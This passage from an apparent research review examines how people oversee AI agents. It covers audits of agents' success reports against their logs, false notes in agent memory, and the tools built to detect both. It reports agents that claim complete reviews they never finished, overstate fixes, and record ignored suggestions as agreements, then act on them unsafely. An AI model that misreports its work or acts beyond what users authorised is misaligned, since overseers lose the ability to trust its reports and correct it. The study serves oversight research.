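The agent's message can also cover less than the overseer thinks. If the engineer had complained about an error message, "resolved" could truthfully mean only that the error message no longer appeared, and she would still need to know whether the backup contained her data. The designer of an alarm system has normally decided which condition an alarm refers to, but someone reading an agent's message has to decide how much it covers.

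None of the trust-repair experiments described above tests this all-clear effect directly. The programming experiment comes closer, because a passing check is an explicit all-clear and participants knew the check was incomplete. But everyone who received a silent defect also received a pass, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

### A promise that the fault will not recur

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a message similar to an agent's report of a repair. After a wrong delivery, the robot explains that a smudge had confused its cameras and adds, "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again." The paper classes this message as an explanation because it gives details relevant to the mistake. It puts an apology with only a promise to prevent a repeat in a separate category of messages that give very little information.

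The longer message contains three claims: that a smudge on the lens caused the wrong delivery, that the lens has been cleaned, and that the fault will not recur. An overseer could check each one separately. A clean lens would confirm the repair, but not that the smudge had caused the wrong delivery. Only later deliveries could show whether the fault had gone, and a person who accepts the third claim may stop checking them.

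An AI agent can make a similar claim by telling its user, "I've saved this to memory, so it will not recur." None of these experiments tests that message, and the robot's promise is a poor substitute for it. Cleaning a lens removes a physical cause, while a saved note helps only if it is accurate and the agent later finds it and acts on it. The robot experiments can't show whether people understand that difference, or whether mentioning memory reassures them more than just saying "fixed".

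Researchers could test whether people check an agent's work differently after it reports saving a note about an error. Participants would watch the agent make an error and correct it, then be randomly assigned to read either that it had corrected the error or that it had corrected the error and saved a note. The same error would return in later tasks without any visible sign, and the researchers would record who opened the file or ran a test that could expose it. The later tasks should also include a different hidden error, to show whether people who stopped looking for the old error had sensibly shifted their attention to new ones or had stopped checking altogether.

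Broken promises have been found to damage trust, but this gives an overseer limited protection because she must first discover that the fault has returned. If an agent's promise has led her to stop checking and the fault gives no sign, her trust in the agent may never fall.

### Summaries in place of logs

An overseer can check a success report by reading the log, but this takes time. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people had 15 minutes to find and correct errors in the work of a group of AI agents. They spent about ten of those minutes reading the agents' messages before trying any changes. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

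Designers therefore try to shorten the record. Narayanan and Feigh investigated how such *information abstraction*, together with dependence on AI, affects supervision in decision-making teams. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite their work in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as one of the reasons to develop new forms of oversight. They also note that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's ability. A summary can make an error easier to find by removing clutter, but it can also omit the step where the error happened, which makes the error impossible to find.

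*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small experiments on this trade-off with a web-browsing agent. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and could follow its work through text, screenshots and a live view of the browser.

Participants often missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's account, which listed three items in a shopping cart that contained only two.

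The second experiment compared three kinds of summary of an agent's finished work. The *flowchart* showed the agent's steps in order. The *citation* summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The *specification* listed the requirements for the answer as a checklist, along with the agent's assumptions. Participants had to judge whether each answer was correct, and they could always open the full record.

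When the answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different questions, some of which may have been easier. Participants' comments still support this ranking. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible plan clearly without showing that the agent carried out a step badly.

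Some people found the specification confusing because it separated the answer from the steps that led to it, and they returned to the full record more often. It also took longer to use than the other summaries, which may partly explain its better results.

### Verdicts and evidence

In the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full record. Participants could click on a requirement to go straight to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for the rest.

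Participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgements. Judging from the reported averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

However, when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the original. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero. The difference could also be larger in ordinary use, because many participants searched the web for the answer themselves, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

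The checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers prepared these marks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick. The tick was easier to notice than the original claim in the long record. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

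A confident AI verdict can reduce people's effort even when they don't trust AI very much. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. Yet they gave the predictions too little weight overall, partly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. A person may decide that a case no longer deserves much work and still prefer a hasty first impression to the AI's answer. An employer who tried to lower people's trust in the AI could therefore make them ignore good predictions without making them investigate more.

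Neither Chanda and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared giving reviewers a verdict with giving them only the evidence. Judging the cited texts seemed to help the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study, but they all saw the AI's answer as well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the ticks and the links to evidence at the same time. A direct comparison would randomly give some reviewers only the verdict, some only the evidence and some both, and then count the wrong answers each group accepted.

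Evidence chosen by the agent limits what users can check. One participant judging the browser agent's answers complained that its citations kept users on the path the agent had taken and gave them no way to compare other sources. Others wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The assumptions list partly met that need, and several people valued it because it revealed choices they would not have known about.

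In the backup case, the agent could support its report with links to the edited script and to a test run without errors. Both links would be genuine, but they wouldn't show that the backup file was empty. A line reading "Contents of the backup file: not checked" would reassure the engineer less but make it much clearer what to do next.

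## Comparisons of agents' reports with their logs

Comparing agents' reports with their logs shows how often someone who believed a report would have been wrong about the work. Unlike the experiments on checking, this method needs no participants, so researchers can apply it to hundreds of sessions, including ones that ended before anyone planned a study. Most of those experiments also used errors that the researchers had chosen in advance.

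### Checking one claim at a time

The researcher splits a report into claims that are each true or false on their own, then looks for the log entries relevant to each one. For "I edited the script", the log must show an edit to that file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accepted claims such as "I did not change the settings" if no logged action touched the file named. About a third of the 20,641 claims in their study described outcomes rather than actions. These are harder to check because a log records that a command ran but often not whether it achieved its purpose.

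Studies also differ in how they treat a claim that the log neither supports nor contradicts. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it contradicts the records or asserts more than they establish, and leave it unresolved if the relevant evidence is missing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* counts a claim as false only if the log contradicts it. In the backup case, "I checked the new backup file" would fail under both rules, but "The nightly backup is working again" would probably fail only under Yang and colleagues' rule.

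Neither rule depends on why the agent made a false claim, so people who disagree about a claim can check the log instead of arguing about the agent's motives.

Some claims are too vague to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a claim to specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "The nightly backup is working again" is more specific but doesn't define "working". Even a precise claim can't be decided if a necessary record is missing.

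### File reviews with unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which a coding agent reviews a large collection of files and writes a short brief. The three code tasks were a security audit, a check of a company's cloud infrastructure and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two were vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. Each collection fit in the context windows of the eight proprietary models, so limited context does not explain why their agents skipped files.

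Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts were neutral and asked agents to say how they had scoped the review. In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one required file unread.

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed full coverage | 409 | 52.8% |
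| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

The researchers call the first two kinds of report misleading. Together they made up 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. A report can also mislead when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it identified 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

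Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage after 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but did not mention that the review was incomplete after another 66%. Someone who looked only for false statements would have ranked it the most honest model.

Admissions of incomplete work seem much more reliable than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the agents' records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 13%. In several of the false reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol said its finished program produced the required output for both test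 cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

### The "touched" rule and the model that judged the reports

OverclaimBench uses a lenient definition of reading. It counts a file as *touched* if the output of one of the agent's tools, such as a search, included even one line that appears in no other file. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs saw every line, so many more reviews would have counted as incomplete under a stricter rule.

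The lenient rule allows for agents that sensibly search for relevant passages instead of reading everything. It helps less when an agent has good reason to ignore a file but doesn't mention doing so, because the benchmark counts that report as misleading. The 52.8% figure includes only explicit false claims, so it is more suitable for readers who think such omissions are acceptable.

Ordinary software determined which files an agent had touched, but a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified what the agent had said about an incomplete review. This judge saw the report and the lists of touched and untouched files, but not the log. It judged each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or had only failed to mention the gap, a distinction that does not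 affect the 80.4% figure. The judge could still have misread a certain phrase the same way every time, and repeating the judgments would not reveal that error.

Comparing a model's verdicts with a person's is a better test, and the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used did badly on it. They hand-coded 99 claims that their matching rules could not place and that the model had judged instead. They found support in the log for 36 of the claims, but the model accepted 66, including 37 of the 63 they rejected. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's count of false claims. Their model had a harder task than OverclaimBench's judge, because it had to find the relevant actions itself.

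### What the false claims concealed

Each OverclaimBench task contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The main reason is probably that agents can't report what they haven't seen. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

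The ratio of 1.8 does not measure the harm done by the false claim itself. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. But an overseer who reads an admission knows that defects may remain and, if the admission is a good one, where to look for them.

One planted defect closely resembles the backup case. The software team's documents showed that a nightly backup had been reporting success for weeks although its remote stage had failed. In one run, Grok-4.6 touched 106 of the 519 documents, said it had read them all, and missed the defect. A manager who relied on its brief would have been falsely assured by both the backup job and the agent.

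Some agents also missed defects in files they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. In those runs, it reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification.

Dividing the reading among several agents improved the reviews. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation to *subagents*, extra agents that the main agent can start. Requiring delegation raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. These figures imply that misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, so users would be misled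 less often overall, but an incomplete review would be less likely to come with a warning.

OverclaimBench's rates apply to long, demanding reviews. The researchers designed the tasks that way partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaims, and they refined them mainly by testing the tasks on Claude Opus.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents' reports contain false claims in ordinary work. They drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share their logs, which yielded 435 suitable reports. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and log, and another verified the results. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

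The researchers used a different set of claims to describe the kinds of false claim agents made. Agents had admitted that the claims in this set were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The researchers could classify 339 of these, some in more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
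| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said a new fix was in a set of changes that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

The 69.3% therefore describes errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. It cannot be applied to the 162 sampled reports. Users may notice overstated success more easily than a faulty explanation, because the original problem often returns.

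In the earlier example of the missing database tables, the agent overstated its success. The edit in the log supports its claim that it had added code to create the tables. Its claim that the tables would now exist when the program needed them requires other evidence, such as a list of tables from the running database. Yang and colleagues class this error as treating an intermediate result as proof that something works, a category that accounted for 56 of the 339 claims. The agent could have written, "I added code to create the tables. I have not checked that they exist." The user would then have known what to check before relying on the repair.

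Sorting out a challenged report took an average of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded time (median 5.57). The recorded time includes the agent's responses and commands but not the gaps before the user's next message, so it leaves out most of the time users spent reading and testing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that frustration may have been with the broken software rather than the report. These figures also exclude the harm from false claims that nobody challenged, which in the backup case could be the loss of the whole customer database.

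Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports covered about the same small share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a report's length is not a good warning sign. They also compared reports with the agents' stated plans. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, but they moved closer to the plan as the work departed from it. An overseer who had approved a plan might therefore find a report most familiar when the agent had departed from that plan. The comparison was coarse because it reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of actions sorted into six types.

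*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checked ten fixes that agents had announced in a live multi-agent system, and 40% of the claims about code failed. Ten claims are too few to estimate a general rate. The announcements also served as the record used for coordination decisions, so a false one could mislead other agents as well as people. A false note that an agent carries into a later session can do the same.

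### FaithDetector and its score

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to make the same comparison automatically. It takes a report and the log that preceded it, picks out the claims it can check, and gives a verdict on each with the evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports. Its macro-F1 score was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% when they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims.

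F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, with *recall*, the share of unfaithful claims that the program flagged. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for unfaithful claims (88.91%) and the F1 for faithful claims (97.21%), so it is higher than the score for unfaithful claims, which an overseer most needs to find. The following counts are implied by the published precision and recall.

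| | Flagged by FaithDetector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 421 | 63 |
| Faithful claims | 42 | 1,830 |

An overseer who checked only the flagged claims would examine 463 instead of 2,356 and would miss 63 of the 484 unfaithful ones, about one in eight. The baseline would have missed 195. Checking so few claims is reasonable if a missed error would waste only a few minutes, but for a claim about a company's only backup, a one-in-eight chance of missing an error is too high to skip a test restore.

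The score leaves out claims that the researchers did not extract or could not settle, and these may be the hardest to judge. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. They tested it on sessions they had not used to design it, but these came from the same collection, so its accuracy on other agents and private company code is unknown. The study also did not test whether developers make better decisions when they see the detector's warnings.

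Some of FaithDetector's mistakes come from requiring too much evidence. One agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, and the researchers accepted this as sufficient evidence. FaithDetector flagged the claim because there was no check for the file afterwards. An overseer might want that extra check for a database but find it tiresome for a routine installation.

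*MCAIR* (2026) uses the model's internal representations, the numerical states produced as it works, to estimate the risk that a report will overstate what the agent has done. In its experiments, this method detected unfaithful reports better than language models acting as judges. It could also detect the risk while the agent was still working and prompt a correction, which reduced the number of unfaithful reports. The method requires access to these internal states, which customers who use a model over the internet usually don't have.

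### Misrepresentation in users' complaints

Users' complaints include failures they discovered outside the log. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, screened 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described an agent failing to carry out a task as its user expected, and extracted 6,623 separate failures from them.

Misrepresentation accounted for 17.3% of these failures. The most common kind was a false account of the agent's own actions (10.3%). In one case, an agent reported updating 15 files, but a user discovered that it had missed one. The other kinds were false accounts of the files or services the agent was working with (3.2%), of the tools it had (3.1%) and of its sources (0.8%). The taxonomy has a separate category, which made up 1.9%, for apparent success that misses the user's purpose, such as a support agent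 marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were gone.

These percentages are shares of the failures found in posts, not of agent sessions or of all 163,487 posts. They cover only failures that users noticed and wrote about. The model that sorted the posts was set to avoid false positives, so it missed about a third of the labels that human annotators assigned in a test sample.

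Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. When asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition, but participants recognised many more after reading example scenarios. They also tended to rate more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice, and they rated false accounts of an agent's actions as both severe and hard to notice. Complaints may therefore underrepresent the failures that overseers most need to know about.

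### Why the rates differ

| Study | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | Incomplete reviews with misleading reports | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench | All reviews with misleading reports | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sampled reports with an unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims among those used to test the detector | 20.5% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Failures described on Reddit that involved false accounts of actions | 10.3% |

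Much of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. A report counts as unfaithful if any of its claims is, so the rate for reports is higher than the rate for claims. The 80.4% is calculated only from reviews in which the agent left at least one file untouched, and the 10.3% only from sessions with a complaint.

The tasks also differed: OverclaimBench gave agents long reviews that created an incentive to skip files, while the sampled coding sessions included whatever work developers were doing. Those developers had agreed to share their logs and worked on public code, and the sample may omit sessions whose results they abandoned. Yang and colleagues kept reports in the total even when some claims remained unresolved, so the 37.2% could be too low for the reports they examined.

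The studies also define a false report differently. OverclaimBench counts a failure to mention unread files but ignores false claims about anything except coverage. Yang and colleagues count any false or unsupported claim about the work, but not omissions alone. Explicit false claims of full coverage appeared in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs, close to the 37.2% from real sessions. The two figures do not confirm each other, because they measure different errors on different tasks.

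All of these audits measure whether agents' reports are accurate, but not how the reports affect the people who read them. A false claim may do no harm to a developer who tests the work anyway, and may lead another to release faulty software, but the audits count both claims the same. To classify claims, Yang and colleagues chose only cases in which the user had noticed a problem. They did not measure how many users noticed a problem among the 162 unfaithful reports in the random sample. To estimate how often people are misled, researchers would need to record whether the user tested each false claim, objected or accepted the work.

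## Tests of what agents write into memory

A developer who receives a false work report can still test the work that day, but a false note in an agent's memory causes harm later, after the session has ended, when the agent may have no other record of what happened. Researchers measure this by giving agents sessions with known content, comparing the stored notes with what happened, and observing what the agents do next.

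### From a session to a stored note

In the backup case, the agent summarizes its session in the note "Nightly backup repaired" and saves it, perhaps merging it with an older note. Weeks later, someone asks whether the company could survive a disk failure. A search finds the notes that best match the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers or acts, often without going back to the original session.

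The status of a statement, meaning whether someone proposed, agreed, attempted or confirmed it, can be lost at several points. In the backup example, it was lost when the note was written. The word "repaired" reported an attempt as a result, when "Edited the script; one trial run gave no error" would have been accurate.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* gives an example of a memory system recording an assistant's suggestion as the user's choice. The assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when her passport expired. The memory system, LangMem, then stored that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", citing a choice she had never made. When later asked to buy another audiobook, all four models given this note followed the supposed preference without checking with her.

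Status can also be lost during search. Another memory system kept both a suggestion and the user's response, but its search returned neither when the subject came up again. A short reply such as "yes, do that" shares few words with a later request, so a search by topic tends to miss it.

A model may fail to use a record even when it is complete. In one test, the assistant suggested sending market reports to clients without approval, and the user replied by asking about basketball. When the user later mentioned that a report was ready, all four models sent it, although they had the whole conversation in context.

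### Suggestions recorded as agreements

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (October 2026) audited two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two language models. The researchers wrote 18-session histories, spread over two to five months, for ten fictional users. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version of the history, but in another asks about grass stains without answering the offer. When a colleague's invitation arrives months later, the agent should accept it if the user agreed to the offer, and otherwise ask first.

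The agents stored 22 to 65% of ignored suggestions, and they recorded 86 to 100% of those as confirmed information or facts about the user. As a result, about 19 to 63% of all ignored suggestions ended up in memory as established. When a user had agreed to something only for certain people or situations, Hermes kept the restriction in 59 to 73% of the notes it stored, and OpenJarvis kept it in 4 to 11%.

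With memory on, the agents were less likely to ask needless questions about suggestions the user had accepted, by 6 to 24 percentage points, but they were also more likely to act on suggestions the user had ignored, by 4 to 14 points. They seldom told the two situations apart. An agent acted on the accepted suggestion and asked about the ignored one in at most 21% of matched pairs.

More detailed notes can make this worse. In a related test, the model Qwen, using a memory system called Mem0, acted on 26% of the suggestions that users had ignored. This rose to 53% when the researchers added the text of the assistant's suggestions to its memory, and fell to 29% when they also added whether the user had accepted each one.

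The histories were artificial and the agents' tools were simulated, so these rates may not hold for real users. OpenJarvis's memory feature is also off by default.

### Following a planted error

An audit can show that a note is wrong, but a wrong note might do no harm if the agent never uses it or has better information elsewhere. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about earlier conversations and images. They chose questions the assistant had answered correctly, changed the notes it needed for them, let it keep updating its memory until the conversation ended, and asked again.

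Any change to a memory can alter a model's later outputs by chance, so the researchers repeated each test with a harmless edit that reordered the sentences of the same notes. When a note contained a plausible wrong value, the assistant answered 45% of the 133 questions incorrectly, compared with 2% after the harmless edit.

The wrong value was still in memory at the end of the conversation in 80% of cases. Wrong answers rose by 68 points when no other note or image contained the correct fact, and by 10 points when one did. An agent that keeps several independent records of an event therefore has some protection, which it loses if it merges them into one summary.

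In 97% of the wrong answers, the assistant quoted the altered note as its evidence. A reviewer who checked only whether the quoted note supported the answer would have approved nearly all of them. Citations helped the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study recognise wrong answers, but those citations were to published medical texts, whereas this assistant cited its own notes.

Deleting a needed fact did less harm than changing it. Deletion raised wrong answers by 25 points, and the fact was still missing at the end in only 65% of cases because later notes sometimes restored it.

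### Wrong notes and missing notes

A coding agent can act on a wrong note, whereas a wrong answer about a photograph is usually harmless. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that a branch of a code repository is unprotected. The note may have been true when the agent wrote it, but if the project has since protected the branch, an agent that trusts the note may try to overwrite the branch's history, which the rules now forbid.

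Peng and colleagues ran a coding agent on 150 tasks, changing only one note in its memory. In 25 of the tasks, the right response was to stop.

| The note that mattered | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the wrong note prevented most of the unsafe actions but restored little of the lost performance, because the agent still lacked the information it needed. Deleting a bad note without replacing it should therefore make an agent safer but not much more useful.

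The tasks show the effect of one bad note but don't measure how often bad notes occur. Peng and colleagues examined 100 real coding sessions. A language model proposed 60 sequences in which an outdated fact seemed to have led to a failed task, a user's correction or an unsafe change. Of these, 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The researchers call these 40 sequences candidates because nobody reran the sessions with the fact corrected.

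### Errors that outlast the evidence against them

An agent can leave an error in its notes even when its latest observation contradicts it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked in a simulated science laboratory and rewrote its progress summary after each step, using the previous summary and its latest observation. At one point the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and said a metal pot held an unknown substance. The observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The new summary corrected the location but still said the pot held the substance.

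The false claim about the pot stayed in the summary even after the agent made further observations of an empty pot. The claim then became vague and finally dropped out, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty. The location error came back after the agent had corrected it. So an error that is missing from the latest summary may still return.

Choi and colleagues picked this one sequence after the fact, so it shows that such persistence can happen but not how common it is. They also warn against judging a memory only by how few errors it keeps, because a summary that discards most of its history loses correct facts along with false ones.

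Errors may also return through the general rules that many agents distil from their past work. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can influence what an agent does on a task, and how the agent then derives a new rule from the log of that task and repeats the mistake. Deleting the original rule would leave both the log and the new rule in place. In the backup case, an agent might conclude from the apparent success that suppressing an error message is a good way to repair a script. It might then apply this rule elsewhere, and each further apparent repair would look like support for it.

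The evidence that this cycle occurs is weaker than the evidence that bad notes do harm. Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of six settings, rules derived from work done under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. Wang and colleagues present this result as an association because the agents may have used the flagged rules, and derived the new ones, on harder tasks.

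### Storing the source and status of a note

The most direct way to avoid losing an arrangement's status is to store it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* tested a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. Before the agent takes an action with consequences, a separate step checks the action against the ledger, and another searches the original conversation for anything the ledger missed.

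The researchers tried this with two models and five kinds of memory. Unauthorised actions fell from 22–57% of the relevant cases to 8–13%. The share of matched pairs handled correctly rose from 6–21% to 36–56%, so the agents still failed on about half or more. Some of the improvement came from the checks alone. In one comparison, the ledger clearly helped the model DeepSeek but did not significantly help Qwen.

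Real conversations are harder to classify than the test histories. In a sample of 395 suggestions that assistants made in real chats, users explicitly agreed to 7%, agreed within stated limits to 2%, and ignored 24%. For another 41%, they continued the activity without explicitly agreeing. A user who replies "Email me the schedule" has accepted one booking but perhaps not a standing arrangement. A ledger with entries for "accepted" and "pending" can record such a reply accurately only if the agent interprets it correctly.

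The status of an agent's own work matters too, although the ledger test did not cover it. In its notes, an agent could mark a problem as "attempted" or "fixed" and name the check that justified "fixed". It would still have to report its checks accurately, and many agents in the log comparisons did not.

### Checking notes against the present

A fact that the developer confirmed in March may no longer be true in October, even if its note is labeled as confirmed. Peng and colleagues' StateWise system therefore checks notes just before the agent acts on them. It removes or changes one note at a time to see whether the agent would choose a different action. If so, it checks that note by inspecting the files or settings, or by asking the developer when the answer depends on what the developer wants. If the note is wrong, the system stores a correction and keeps the old version for reference, and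 the agent plans again.

The agent with StateWise reached a correct and safe outcome in 93.3% of the 150 tasks and took no unsafe actions, even though it started from wrong notes. It reached a correct and safe outcome in 80.7% of tasks when it had correct notes but no StateWise, so the system's other checks and questions probably helped too.

Simpler measures were less effective. Asking a simulated developer to approve each action prevented unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct, since a refusal does not show the agent what to do instead. On a separate set of 150 tasks, the researchers reminded the agent to look at the project's current state. It looked in 105 of them, but 42.0% of outcomes were correct and 15.3% of runs still included an unsafe action.

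In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything except the stored memory between tasks. Agents that kept the wrong note succeeded in 1% of the later tasks, compared with 92.7% for agents whose note StateWise had corrected.

Checking notes only against other notes is less reliable. Jiang and colleagues had a model review its own memory after each answer, without telling it whether the answer was right. On one set of 1,711 questions, this corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right ones wrong. In the tests with planted wrong values, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of cases. If every version of a note contains the same mistake, only evidence from outside the memory can reveal it, which for the backup note means opening the file.

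### Rolling back what depended on a bad note

If an agent wrongly notes "Nightly backup repaired" and later relies on that to note that the company is ready for a disk failure, correcting the first note would leave the second uncorrected. To find such notes, a system would have to record which earlier notes the agent was using when it wrote each new one. StateWise keeps the history of each correction, and Jiang and colleagues' system can rebuild a note from its earlier versions or the original conversation, but both repair only the faulty note, not what followed from it.

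Wang and colleagues tested a way to reduce the need for rollback. Their agents kept the logs and outcomes of past tasks, derived guidance afresh for each new task, and discarded it afterward. Across nine combinations of models and simulated tasks, these agents succeeded in 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only derived guidance and 53.5% for agents that stored only logs. In all four settings of a more direct comparison, agents that discarded the guidance did better than otherwise similar agents that saved it, by 3 to 28 points.

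This doesn't remove every trace of an error, because a log of work done under bad guidance remains available. Stored guidance isn't always harmful, though. Wang and colleagues tested an agent on 30 tasks using rules they supplied, and it succeeded on 40% with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with wrong rules. The last two results differ by only one task.

### People who read the memory or never open it

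These results all concern what agents answered or did. None of the studies measured whether people who read an agent's memory notice false notes, or whether just knowing that the memory exists leads people to check the agent's work less.

The behaviour of Hermes and OpenJarvis suggests one way memory could weaken oversight without changing anyone's trust. With memory on, the agents asked fewer needless questions. Users would presumably welcome this, but questions also give them a chance to discover misunderstandings. If an agent records an ignored suggestion as an agreement, the user may not find out until the agent acts, unless she opens the memory and remembers the conversation well enough to spot the error.

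Peng and colleagues' results also depend on simulated developers who answer the system's questions correctly. A real developer may not remember whether she approved an arrangement three months ago. If she guesses yes, the system will store her guess as a confirmed fact.

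## Field studies of automated decision support

In field studies, researchers observe people such as officials and doctors, who may use the same tool every working day on cases where a mistake can harm someone. Experiments usually last an hour or two, and participants often know that nobody will suffer if they follow bad advice. But field researchers can seldom decide who receives a tool or when it fails, so most of their findings have rival explanations.

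### Policies that require human oversight

Many governments let officials use scoring software for important decisions on condition that a person oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind and argues that people cannot do what they require. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the software. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that overseers can override the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

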